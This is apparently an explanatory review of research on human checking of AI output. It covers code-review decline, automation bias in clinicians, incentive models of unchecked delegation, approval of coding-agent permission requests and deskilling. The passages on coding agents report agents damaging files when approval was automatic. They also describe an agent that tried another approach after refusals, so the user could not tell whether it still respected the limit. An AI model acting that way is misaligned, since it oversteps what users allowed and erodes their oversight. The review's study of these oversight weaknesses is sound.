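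The researchers counted a merged pull request as reviewed if someone other than its author submitted a formal review within eight weeks. For reviewed pull requests, they also counted the comments people left on specific lines, per thousand lines changed. They detected AI use from traces such as a "Generated with Claude Code" footer or an agent's account name. By the last quarter, 17% of pull requests had such traces. This is a minimum for AI use, because many tools leave no traces.

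The researchers treated 42 high-volume accounts, each with at least 300 merged pull requests in a single quarter, as a separate group. Among the other regular contributors, the median amount of code submitted per quarter rose by 183% between early 2024 and mid-2026.

The table compares March 2024 with June 2026. The pooled rate counts every pull request equally, so busy repositories dominate it. The weighted rate gives more weight to repositories with more active contributors.

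| Group | Month | Reviewed (pooled) | Reviewed (weighted) | Comments per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI detected | March 2024 | 78.0% | 74.1% | 3.90 |
| No AI detected | June 2026 | 78.8% | 78.2% | 1.82 |
| AI detected | June 2026 | 71.2% | 78.1% | 1.44 |
| High-volume accounts | March 2024 | 48.2% | 42.7% | 1.35 |
| High-volume accounts | June 2026 | 19.8% | 43.9% | 0.80 |

Outside the high-volume accounts, people still reviewed most pull requests, but they commented about half as much per line. In the 332 repositories that were active throughout, comments on code without detected AI use fell from 4.04 per thousand lines to 2.11, so the drop is not due to new, less careful projects joining the sample. This fits the idea that projects kept human review but made it less thorough.

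People commented on individual lines in only 3% to 7% of pull requests from high-volume accounts, compared with 20% to 26% of other pull requests. Meanwhile, the high-volume accounts' share of merged pull requests rose from 4.7% to 15.2%.

Several results weaken this explanation, though. AI-written changes seem to get less review in the pooled figures, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. That gap disappears under contributor weighting, so a few busy repositories probably produce it. The collapse in review of high-volume accounts also disappears under this weighting, and in the 332 constantly active repositories, these accounts' review rate was still 43.6% in June 2026. The researchers selected the accounts by volume and did not examine what they submitted, so some may send routine automated updates that need little review.

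Comments per line also fall when pull requests get longer. Dividing the study's monthly totals shows that, excluding high-volume accounts, the average reviewed pull request grew from about 370 changed lines to about 630, while the number of comments on it fell by only a fifth, from 1.45 to 1.14. The line counts also include automatically generated files, which reviewers may reasonably skip. So the halving of comments per line overstates the drop in attention to each change, although longer changes should normally get more attention.

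In total, reviewers wrote about twice as many line comments in the second quarter of 2026 as in the first quarter of 2024, on more than four times as many lines. If comments are a fair measure of effort, review capacity grew, but load grew faster. However, a reviewer can read carefully and write nothing, and fewer comments per line could also mean that the code was better or that an AI reviewer had already pointed out the small faults. Bodkin and colleagues did not count the bugs that got through, so their data can't show that reviewers became less likely to catch them. They call the decline in comments per line only "suggestive" of reduced attention, but they cite earlier research in which the amount of participation in code review predicted the number of defects after release.

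### Review as the bottleneck

The largest AI developers write even more of their code with AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each put the share at 75% or more of new code, according to Bodkin and colleagues. Anthropic's share was in the low single digits before it launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic reports that human code review "has become a new bottleneck" as the volume of code has grown.

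Anthropic explains this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the steps which haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole process. Tate and Yang described the old division of labour as 80 hours of drafting for every 20 hours of review. If AI makes drafting eight times faster, the job takes 30 hours instead of 100, and review accounts for two thirds of it. Even if drafting were instant, the 20 hours of review would remain. A manager who wants to go faster still has little left to cut except review, so the pressure on reviewers increases as drafting gets faster.

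Some people at AI companies have largely stopped reading code. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, wrote that people had still been reading it one or one and a half model generations earlier. These personal remarks don't show how common the habit is. Anthropic has a version of Claude read every proposed change before it is merged, so code that no person reads may still be checked.

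*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) notes that large organisations with many connected repositories were short of review capacity before agents began to propose changes. But code output has recently grown much faster. According to Anthropic, GitHub handled about one billion commits (saved changes to code) in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, a rate of about 14 billion a year. Many commits are never meant for anyone else to review, so this growth is better evidence of how easy code has become to produce than of how much review is missing.

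### Surges in submissions

Institutions that accept work from the public have less control over volume than companies do. Volunteer moderators screen papers for arXiv, the server where researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science post preprints. In October 2025, its computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review. The Decoder reports that moderators faced a surge of review articles that were probably AI-generated, many with little original insight.

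Physics Today shows that submissions to arXiv had been growing for three decades, so not all of the load comes from AI. But growth can now be very fast. Naito cites a count in which mathematics submissions from January to August 2026 were 33.5% higher than in the same months of 2025. If that rate continued, doubling the number of moderators would absorb only about 2.4 years of growth. Posting a preprint takes much less checking than publishing a journal article, so the larger burden will come if these papers go on to journals.

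Some peer reviewers already seem to be having AI write their reviews. Naito cites an estimate that AI entirely wrote 21% of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference.

The most abrupt surge was in Japan. The Japan Patent Office's *Preliminary Statistical Data on Filing Applications and Requests* (2026) lists 30,507 patent applications in November 2025 and 82,188 in December. The office reports that the December figure was 168.9% higher than a year earlier. It gives no cause, but Naito cites a trade publication that linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

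Filings from January to November 2025 came to about 276,000, almost exactly the same as a year earlier, so December accounts for all of the 16.8% annual increase. A single month cannot show compound growth. An office can work through one burst by letting applications wait, if no more follow. Jones Day's *Japan Patent Office Publishes Its Yearly Status Report For 2026* (2026) describes registration rates and examination times as stable, but this is reassuring only about earlier applications. Applicants in Japan have three years to request examination, so many of the December filings may not reach an examiner until 2027 or 2028.

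## Why do people approve work they have not checked?

People sometimes approve AI work unchecked because they lack time, but they also do it when they have time, and the reason may be incentive, psychology or both. Checking takes effort and mostly benefits the employer or the client, so a reviewer may sensibly decide to skip it. Or the reviewer may want to catch errors and miss them anyway, because people pay less attention to a machine that is usually right and doubt themselves when they disagree with it. Employers can pay reviewers to do checks they are skipping on purpose, but money will help less if reviewers believe they have already checked.

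### A worker who gains by not checking

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models the incentive explanation mathematically. In the model, a worker can do a task by hand, pass on AI's work unchecked, or check AI's work and redo the task by hand if they find an error. The worker chooses the option that is best for them, and the institution receives the resulting work.

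| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| w | chance that the worker succeeds by hand | 0.75 |
| p | AI's error rate | 0.35 |
| β | the worker's efficiency, from 0 to 1 | 0.4 |
| m | cost to the worker of doing the task by hand, 5(1 − β) | 3 |
| α | the worker's checking ability, from 0 to 1 | varies |
| e | effort spent on checking, from 0 to 1, which costs the worker e | the worker chooses |
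| d | detection probability, 1 − 1/(1 + 2αe) | depends on α and e |

Success is worth 8 to the worker, and failure costs the worker 6. The institution has more at stake, so it gains 14 from success and loses 12 from failure. It also bears 30% of the worker's costs, for example through pay. Running the AI costs nothing. If S is the chance of success and K is the worker's total cost, then

value to the worker = 8S − 6(1 − S) − K = 14S − 6 − K

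value to the institution = 14S − 12(1 − S) − 0.3K = 26S − 12 − 0.3K.

A worker who does the task by hand succeeds with probability S = w and spends effort K = m. With AI, the task succeeds if the AI gets it right, or if the worker catches the AI's error and then succeeds by hand. If the AI errs with probability p and the worker catches an error with probability d, then S = (1 − p) + p × d × w. The expected effort is K = e + p × d × m, where e is the effort of checking and p × d × m is the expected effort of redoing the work.

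| The worker's choice | Chance of success | Cost to the worker | Value to the worker | Value to the institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the task by hand | 75% | 3.0 | 1.5 | 6.6 |
| Use AI without checking | 65% | 0 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Use AI and check (α = 1) | 80% | 1.2 | 3.9 | 8.4 |

The institution's standard for acceptable work is 6.4, which this worker meets by hand. Unchecked AI work falls well short of that standard, but the worker gains twice as much from approving it as from doing the task. This is because the worker avoids all the effort of the task and loses less than the institution does if the work fails. A worker with a checking ability of 1 gains even more by checking. That worker does best with a checking effort of about 0.65, which catches 56% of the AI's errors and leaves the institution better off than it was without AI.

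Weak checkers, by contrast, do no checking. Catching an error lets the worker redo the task, which is worth 14 × 0.75 − 3 = 7.5. The AI errs 35% of the time, so catching every error would be worth 0.35 × 7.5 = 2.625 per task. The first bit of effort raises d, the share of errors caught, at a rate of 2α, so it returns 2α × 2.625 = 5.25α per unit. Each unit of effort also lowers the worker's payoff by 1, so if α is below 1/5.25, or about 0.19, even the first bit of checking leaves the worker worse off.

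If a worker at that threshold checked as hard as possible anyway, the institution's value would rise from 4.9 to about 6.4, while the worker's would fall from 3.1 to 2.8. The institution could easily compensate the worker for this loss if it could see how hard people check. Huang and colleagues consider a reward of 0.2 per unit of checking effort, which in this example would lower the threshold from 0.19 to about 0.15.

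Workers just above the threshold do check, but so lightly that the institution would have been better off if they had never used AI. The institution reaches its standard of 6.4 only when α is about 0.34, and matches the 6.6 it got from manual work when α is about 0.37.

### Why behaviour flips, and how better AI can make things worse

In this model, a small difference between two workers can lead one to delegate every task and the other to delegate none. If a worker delegates a share x of the tasks, the total value to the worker is x times the value of delegating plus (1 − x) times the value of working by hand. This total is linear in x, so the worker does best by delegating everything or nothing, whichever has the higher value.

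For workers who cannot check at all, delegating lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points. This reduces their expected payoff by 14 × 0.10 = 1.4 but saves them m, the effort of doing the work by hand. A worker with m = 1.39 does everything by hand and the institution gets about 7.1, while a worker with m = 1.41 delegates everything and the institution gets 4.9. A manager who watched m rise gradually would have no warning before the quality of the work fell sharply.

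Real workers often delegate some tasks and keep others. Huang and colleagues show that the jump becomes a gradual change when delegating gets harder for the worker as the delegated share of the work grows. Unchecked delegation still causes harm in this case.

A better AI can trigger the same switch. An efficient worker might have a manual cost of 1.25, succeed 75% of the time by hand, and have almost no ability to check the AI's work. When the AI succeeds 65% of the time, working by hand is worth 3.25 to the worker and delegating is worth 3.1, so the worker does the task by hand and the institution gets 7.1. If the AI's success rate rises to 70%, it is still less reliable than the worker, but delegating is now worth 3.8. The worker therefore delegates, and the institution's value falls to 6.2.

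The loss is temporary if the AI keeps improving. This worker switches when the AI's success rate passes about 66%, and the institution's value returns to its old level when the rate reaches about 74%. Between those rates, the institution would be better off with a worse AI. Training people to check can also lower the institution's value slightly. When α reaches about 0.35, a worker with a manual cost of 1 switches from manual work to checked AI work, and the value drops from 7.2 to 7.0.

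Huang and colleagues chose these numbers to make the effects visible. They also show how to estimate the model's quantities from real data, using one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. Working alone, the clinician got every finding right in 17 cases and the AI in 14. With the AI's help, the clinician got 15 right but took 117 seconds per case instead of 173. In the model's terms, the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. Faster work, slightly worse results and little checking are what we would expect if the incentive explanation were right, though a difference of two cases for one person proves nothing.

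### Automation bias

Workers in the model know the AI's error rate and deliberately leave some errors for others to suffer. Psychologists have long studied a different problem, automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence or without looking for any. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, describe two resulting kinds of error, errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the machine did not flag it.

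Complacency, which is closely related to automation bias, means relying on a machine because it seems to work, and so monitoring it too little. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey explained both by how people divide their limited attention, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). Someone with several tasks gives the least attention to the one that seems to be going well.

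Most of the experiments are on doctors. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. The AI improved their results overall, but in about 7% of the consultations, an expert abandoned a correct estimate because of a wrong one from the AI. Earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%. These reversals were no more common under time pressure, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth.

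In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians also answered dermatology questions alone before seeing the AI's answer. Across 736 decisions, their accuracy rose from 70.8% alone to 82.6% with the AI. The researchers used errors the AI made itself rather than planting them. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, and in 17 of those the physician switched to the AI's answer.

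Citations made a large difference. Doctors who thought that none of the AI's sources supported its wrong answer kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 decisions, compared with 8 of 23 among those who thought at least one source did. The numbers are small, and the doctors themselves judged whether a source gave support, so some may have found a source convincing because they already believed the AI's answer. Still, the result is worrying for anyone who hopes references will make AI work easier to check, because a false claim may get past a reviewer more easily when a real reference seems to support it.

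Training does not remove the problem. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. The researchers had inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions for one group, and that group scored significantly lower than the group with error-free suggestions. Because both groups had help from AI, the trial does not show whether physicians with bad advice did worse than they would have done alone.

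*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The rate for very experienced radiologists fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers wrote the suggestions to test the radiologists, so these figures do not measure how often a real product misleads them.

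Similar errors occur in practice. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of automated readings of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in about a quarter of cases, and in 10% the error led to unnecessary drugs.

"Automation bias" may be a misleading name, because wrong advice from people can do the same harm. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy under either label.

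The AI label had little effect on programmers either. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. A note that the author had used AI did not change the ratings of the code or its author, but a label describing the author as a senior engineer raised both. Nearly all the participants used AI to write code themselves, so they had little reason to find the note alarming or impressive. Some left no comments on buggy code, and partway through the study the researchers began requiring at least one comment.

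### How often people approve what coding agents do

The best data on approval in everyday use comes from coding agents, which often ask permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%.

A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless, because a careful user would approve 97 of every 100 commands if 97 were harmless and wanted. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they do read some of what it shows them. A plan describes the work in terms the user knows, but a command may reveal very little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script. The request looks routine, but approving it authorises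 whatever code the script contains.

To find out whether people would notice a bad request, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers through a research firm to do coding work. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

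The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also sells Claude Code and used this result to justify replacing the requests with an automatic check. Even so, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, and the sample is far larger than in the medical experiments.

Many users avoid permission requests altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. New users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and the share passes 40% after roughly 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so some have probably moved from approving each step to watching the work as it happens.

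*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of coding agents damaging or mishandling files. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, usually to avoid answering hundreds of approval requests in a session. In 31, the approval request lacked an explanation of what the command would do. The reports cover only failures, so they can't be used to estimate how often automatic approval leads to such problems.

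Refusing an agent's request also takes effort. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) quotes a user who refused several requests, then saw the agent try another approach and couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. The researchers suggest that people may keep approving requests out of habit, fatigue or a need to get on with their work, even if their trust in the agent hasn't grown.

Developers say much the same about themselves. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Sixty-four percent said they often approve at least one type of action, such as running destructive commands or reading files with passwords, without looking closely. The share was 61% among those who carefully review most or all AI-written code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

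In the survey, people who gave their agents more freedom also tended to approve more actions without looking. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behavior, but few people would falsely claim to be careless.

### Why rare errors get through

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, because they stop looking sooner when they expect to find nothing. In a classic 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers searched cluttered images for tools, much as baggage screeners look for weapons. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

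The incentive model leads to the same result even when the worker's attention doesn't lapse. When the AI errs 35% of the time, the best choice for the worker from the earlier example, with a checking ability of 1, is to catch 56% of the errors, and 15% of all outputs contain an error that gets through. If the AI's error rate falls to 10%, there is less to gain from checking, so the worker catches 18% of the errors, and 8% of outputs contain one that gets through. The AI makes 71% fewer errors, but the number missed falls by less than half. Once the error rate drops below about 6.7%, the worker stops checking.

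Skipping a check that almost never finds an error is often the right decision, for the institution as well as the worker. It becomes dangerous when the rare error would be a disaster and the person who decides whether to check would suffer little of the harm.

The falling refusal rate in Anthropic's experiment also fits both explanations. Testers may have become tired or got into the habit of clicking "approve". They may also have learned, correctly, that the previous 50 requests were harmless, and concluded that the next one was not worth reading. The rate may also have fallen because the testers who reached 50 requests were the ones who worked fastest and read least.

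This matters for the medical experiments because Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the later suggestions wrong, far more than most hospitals would accept from a product. Doctors who see one wrong suggestion in several hundred might well miss a larger share of them than the radiologists did. But they would also see far fewer, so the total harm could still be much smaller.

### Telling incentive from psychology

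To test why people skip checks, researchers could vary the reward for catching a planted error while telling everyone the AI's true error rate and keeping the work the same. If people caught far more errors when the reward was large, they had been skipping checks on purpose. If they still missed most errors when each catch was worth a day's pay, the cause would be inattention or misplaced trust. None of the recent experiments on doctors and programmers described above tested this, so the evidence is indirect.

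Some of the evidence favours an explanation based on incentives, in which people weigh the effort of a check against its benefit. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance on AI when checking the answer was easy compared with solving the problem alone. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line displays of what has changed, were less likely to approve four types of risky action without a close look. A diff gives people something concrete and easy to check. But easier checks also demand less attention, so this evidence does not rule out a psychological explanation.

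The strongest evidence for a psychological explanation is that people give up correct answers even when doing so saves them no work. The pathologists and dermatologists had already done the task before they saw the AI's answer, so keeping their own answer would have taken no extra work. Workers in Huang and colleagues' model delegate to avoid work, so the model cannot explain why these doctors changed their minds.

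The doctors who changed their minds were not necessarily being irrational. In 219 decisions in Chanda and colleagues' study, either the doctor or the AI was right at first, but not both. The AI was right in 171 of them, so a doctor who always sided with it would have got 171 right. The actual doctors, who sometimes switched and sometimes kept their own answer, got 141 right. On average, they trusted the AI too little in these decisions, although they sometimes trusted it when it was wrong. Deferring to a more accurate adviser can be sensible even if it means accepting an occasional error, but someone whose policy is to defer no longer provides an independent check.

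People also seem to be poor judges of whether AI has helped them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after consulting an AI. Sixty-five became more accurate and 26 became less accurate. Both groups reported being influenced more by the AI than students whose accuracy did not change, but those who became less accurate could not reliably tell that the AI had hurt their performance. Unlike the developers who told Wu and colleagues that they approve actions without looking closely, these students were unaware of their error, and rewarding them for accuracy would not have made them aware of it.

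Warning people that an AI may be wrong can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, which contained serious planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on assessments by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Their pay and responsibility stayed the same, so the warnings must have affected their attention or trust. The traffic light also showed them where an error was likely, which made checking easier.

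Warnings can also draw reviewers' attention to the wrong place. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code with the help of AI-written reviews. They found more minor faults but no more serious ones, and they saved no time. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. This is practical for a diagnosis that takes a minute, but someone checking a 50-page report would have to write their own version first.

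### Does accountability make people check?

Both explanations suggest that people would check more if they had to answer for the result, because a failure would hurt them more and they would have a reason to pay attention. The best-known evidence is from an experiment on automated aids in simulated flight tasks, published in 2000 by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues. They told some participants that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Those participants made fewer errors of omission and commission.

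Professional pilots were harder to influence. In a 1998 simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, telling pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt responsible for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. But the researchers found this link only after looking back through the data, and conscientious pilots may both feel more responsible and check more. So the study does not show that employers can make people feel responsible by assigning them responsibility. Some pilots also remembered seeing confirming signals that had never appeared, so a pilot can sincerely sign off on a check that never happened.

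What reviewers are accountable for also matters. A reviewer who has to explain every late report but hardly ever a wrong one has good reason to approve quickly. Even a reviewer who sincerely promises to be careful may still miss an error because it is hidden or because they lack the knowledge to recognise it.

Surveys of programmers are mixed. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 448 Microsoft developers, who said they would accept less AI autonomy in work for which they were responsible. The survey by Wu and colleagues asked developers what they actually do. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without a close look, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowing about an incident evidently did not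 make most developers careful. It need not have made them less careful, though, because heavy users may still hear about more incidents and also see more requests.

Developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did. This was true for six of the seven types of action in the survey, even though these 65 developers should have felt the most accountable.

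## Does automation wear away the skill needed to check it?

Making reviewers accountable achieves little if they can no longer recognise an error. Bainbridge warned in 1983 that people who stop doing a task by hand lose the skill they need to take over from the machine. With AI, experts could lose skills they no longer use, learners might never acquire them, and organisations might stop training future reviewers. An organisation can give a rusty expert more practice within weeks, but training new experts takes years.

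### Learning with an AI assistant

The best experiment on learners is by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for running several operations at once. None of the programmers had used it before. Half of them, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant that saw their code and could write complete, correct solutions. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to do two tasks and was told to finish as fast as possible. They then took a quiz without AI on debugging, reading code and the ideas behind the library, all of which a person needs to check AI-written code.

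In Anthropic's *AI assistance coding skills*, programmers who used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, while those without it averaged 67%. If AI made no difference, a gap this large would arise only about 1% of the time. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be due to chance. Some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap in scores was widest on debugging, probably because the programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them.

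Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| How the programmer used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had AI debug or verify the code repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
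| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The people who asked the AI only about concepts did almost as well as those without AI. But the groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so better learners may have been the ones who chose to ask about concepts. The experiment also tested people straight after one short session, and more than half of them had programmed for at least seven years. It shows that AI can stop people learning something new on the job, but it didn't test what happens to a beginner who works with AI for years. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss of learning with coding agents, which require fewer questions from the user.

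*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found the opposite effect. Undergraduates learned about an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay on it, with or without AI. Those with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a knowledge test they took without it, and the gain was still there a week later. AI made little difference to the quality of their essays. Perhaps AI helps people learn what it can explain but hinders skills they learn by fixing their own mistakes. That would fit the gap in debugging, but neither experiment tested this explanation.

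Finished work doesn't show whether a learner used AI to practise more or used it instead of practising. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice site that doesn't enforce any limit on AI, and linked them to the entrants of two contests that ban AI and supervise people in person. The results suggest that the contests admit people who use AI to practise more and exclude those who use it as a substitute for practice. Supervision matters for such tests, because in two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, a quarter or more of the people told not to use AI used it anyway.

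### Experienced doctors without their AI

The main evidence on experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors, with an average of 28 years of experience, at four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths in late 2021. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others. In examinations without AI, the adenoma detection rate (the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma) fell from 28.4% in the three months before the AI was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after (95% confidence interval for the drop 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

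Other changes at the centres could explain the drop. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, midway through the study, and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences between patients probably remained. Zhou also notes that the study lacks data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they search most carefully. If busier doctors hurried, they would have found less with or without AI. Even on days with AI, the detection rate was 25.3%, lower than before the centres had it, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment.

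The number of advanced adenomas found per examination also stayed the same. Margondai and colleagues cite critics who find this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

If AI did cause the drop, the doctors may have become less attentive rather than less skilled, since three months is a short time to lose skills built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. In an experiment Zhou describes, doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when AI was helping. A habit like this might fade soon after doctors stop using AI.

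Two other studies found no decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For experienced doctors, this rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, but some of them did few examinations in that phase, and once the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors, the rate was about the same as at the start.

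This result is reassuring about lasting harm, but it does not contradict the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues measured performance after AI was withdrawn, while the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors is also compatible with a fall of about five points. Because AI did not help those doctors find more polyps, they may never have relied on it much.

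*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) is a closer comparison. At a single Japanese centre with AI in half of its examination rooms, detection without AI did not decline over three years. The study covered 53 doctors, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), more than the Polish and Norwegian studies combined. Its weakness is that doctors normally improve over three years, which could hide some loss of skill. Overall, the evidence that AI makes experienced doctors worse comes from one short study with serious confounders, and nobody has shown that the effect lasts.

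### The Missing Junior Loop

Many senior reviewers learned to spot errors by doing routine work for years. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that AI breaks this path. Once AI does routine work more cheaply than juniors, firms stop giving it to juniors, and fewer people gain the experience to check the AI. They call this the Missing Junior Loop. With some of the letters changed, their equation is

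yearly change in H = δ × E^γ × (W + σP)^(1 − γ) − λH.

H is the stock of expertise, E is time spent in education, W is time spent on routine work and P is time spent on simulated practice. σ, from 0 to 1, measures how well simulation substitutes for real work. A higher γ, between 0 and 1, means the skill depends more on theory. λ is the share of expertise lost each year, and δ sets how fast people learn.

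Because the terms are multiplied, education cannot fully replace practice. If W and P are both zero, nobody gains any expertise, however long they study. Suppose γ is 0.5 and firms cut juniors' routine work by three quarters without adding simulation. New expertise then forms half as fast, because the square root of a quarter is a half, and the stock of expertise eventually halves too. The stock shrinks slowly while today's experts still work, so firms can save money for years before they run short of reviewers.

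Catalini and colleagues propose simulation as the remedy, and they expect AI to make it much better. If σ is 0.5, two hours of simulation replace one hour of routine work. Paying for it may be the harder problem. Juniors used to learn while doing work that earned the firm money, but simulated practice earns nothing, and a competitor can hire the junior once trained.

The Missing Junior Loop is a plausible prediction, but there is evidence only for its first step, that firms need fewer juniors. Catalini and colleagues cite 2025 research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that documents falling demand for entry-level workers in occupations exposed to AI. This research does not show that there will be too few capable reviewers, because the remaining juniors might learn faster, or experienced people might move in from other fields. Margondai and colleagues, writing in July 2026, say that the shift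 of human work towards checking is still barely visible in labour-market data.

### Required practice in aviation and nuclear power

Airlines have dealt with automation for much longer. In a 2014 simulator study by Casner and colleagues, pilots who relied on automation kept most of their ability to fly by hand. Margondai and colleagues report that the skills that suffered were keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Checking AI work depends on similar skills.

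*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes how regulators responded. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration cited an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to include manual flying in normal operations and training. In 2016, government inspectors found that the agency could not tell how often pilots flew by hand. Airline pilots must also have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days.

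Some evidence suggests that practice helps. Among 126 randomly chosen airline pilots, recent flying predicted performance on a manual landing approach better than total experience. But this is a correlation, and pilots who fly by hand more often may differ in other ways. The test also measured control of the aircraft, the skill that automation seems to harm least. Three landings every 90 days probably do little for a pilot's ability to diagnose a failure.

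The US rules for nuclear reactor operators are closer to what a reviewer of AI work would need. Operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. Those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before they return to duty. Operators also practise specified emergencies every year, on a simulator if necessary, and take an annual operating test. Gan and Gan cite no evidence on how much worse operators would perform without these rules.

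### How much skill to keep in reserve

Gan and Gan's own question is how much human skill an organisation should maintain for times when its automated checker fails. They measure skill with d′, a standard index that is different from the detection probability d. It takes account of false alarms, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of sound work wrongly flagged).

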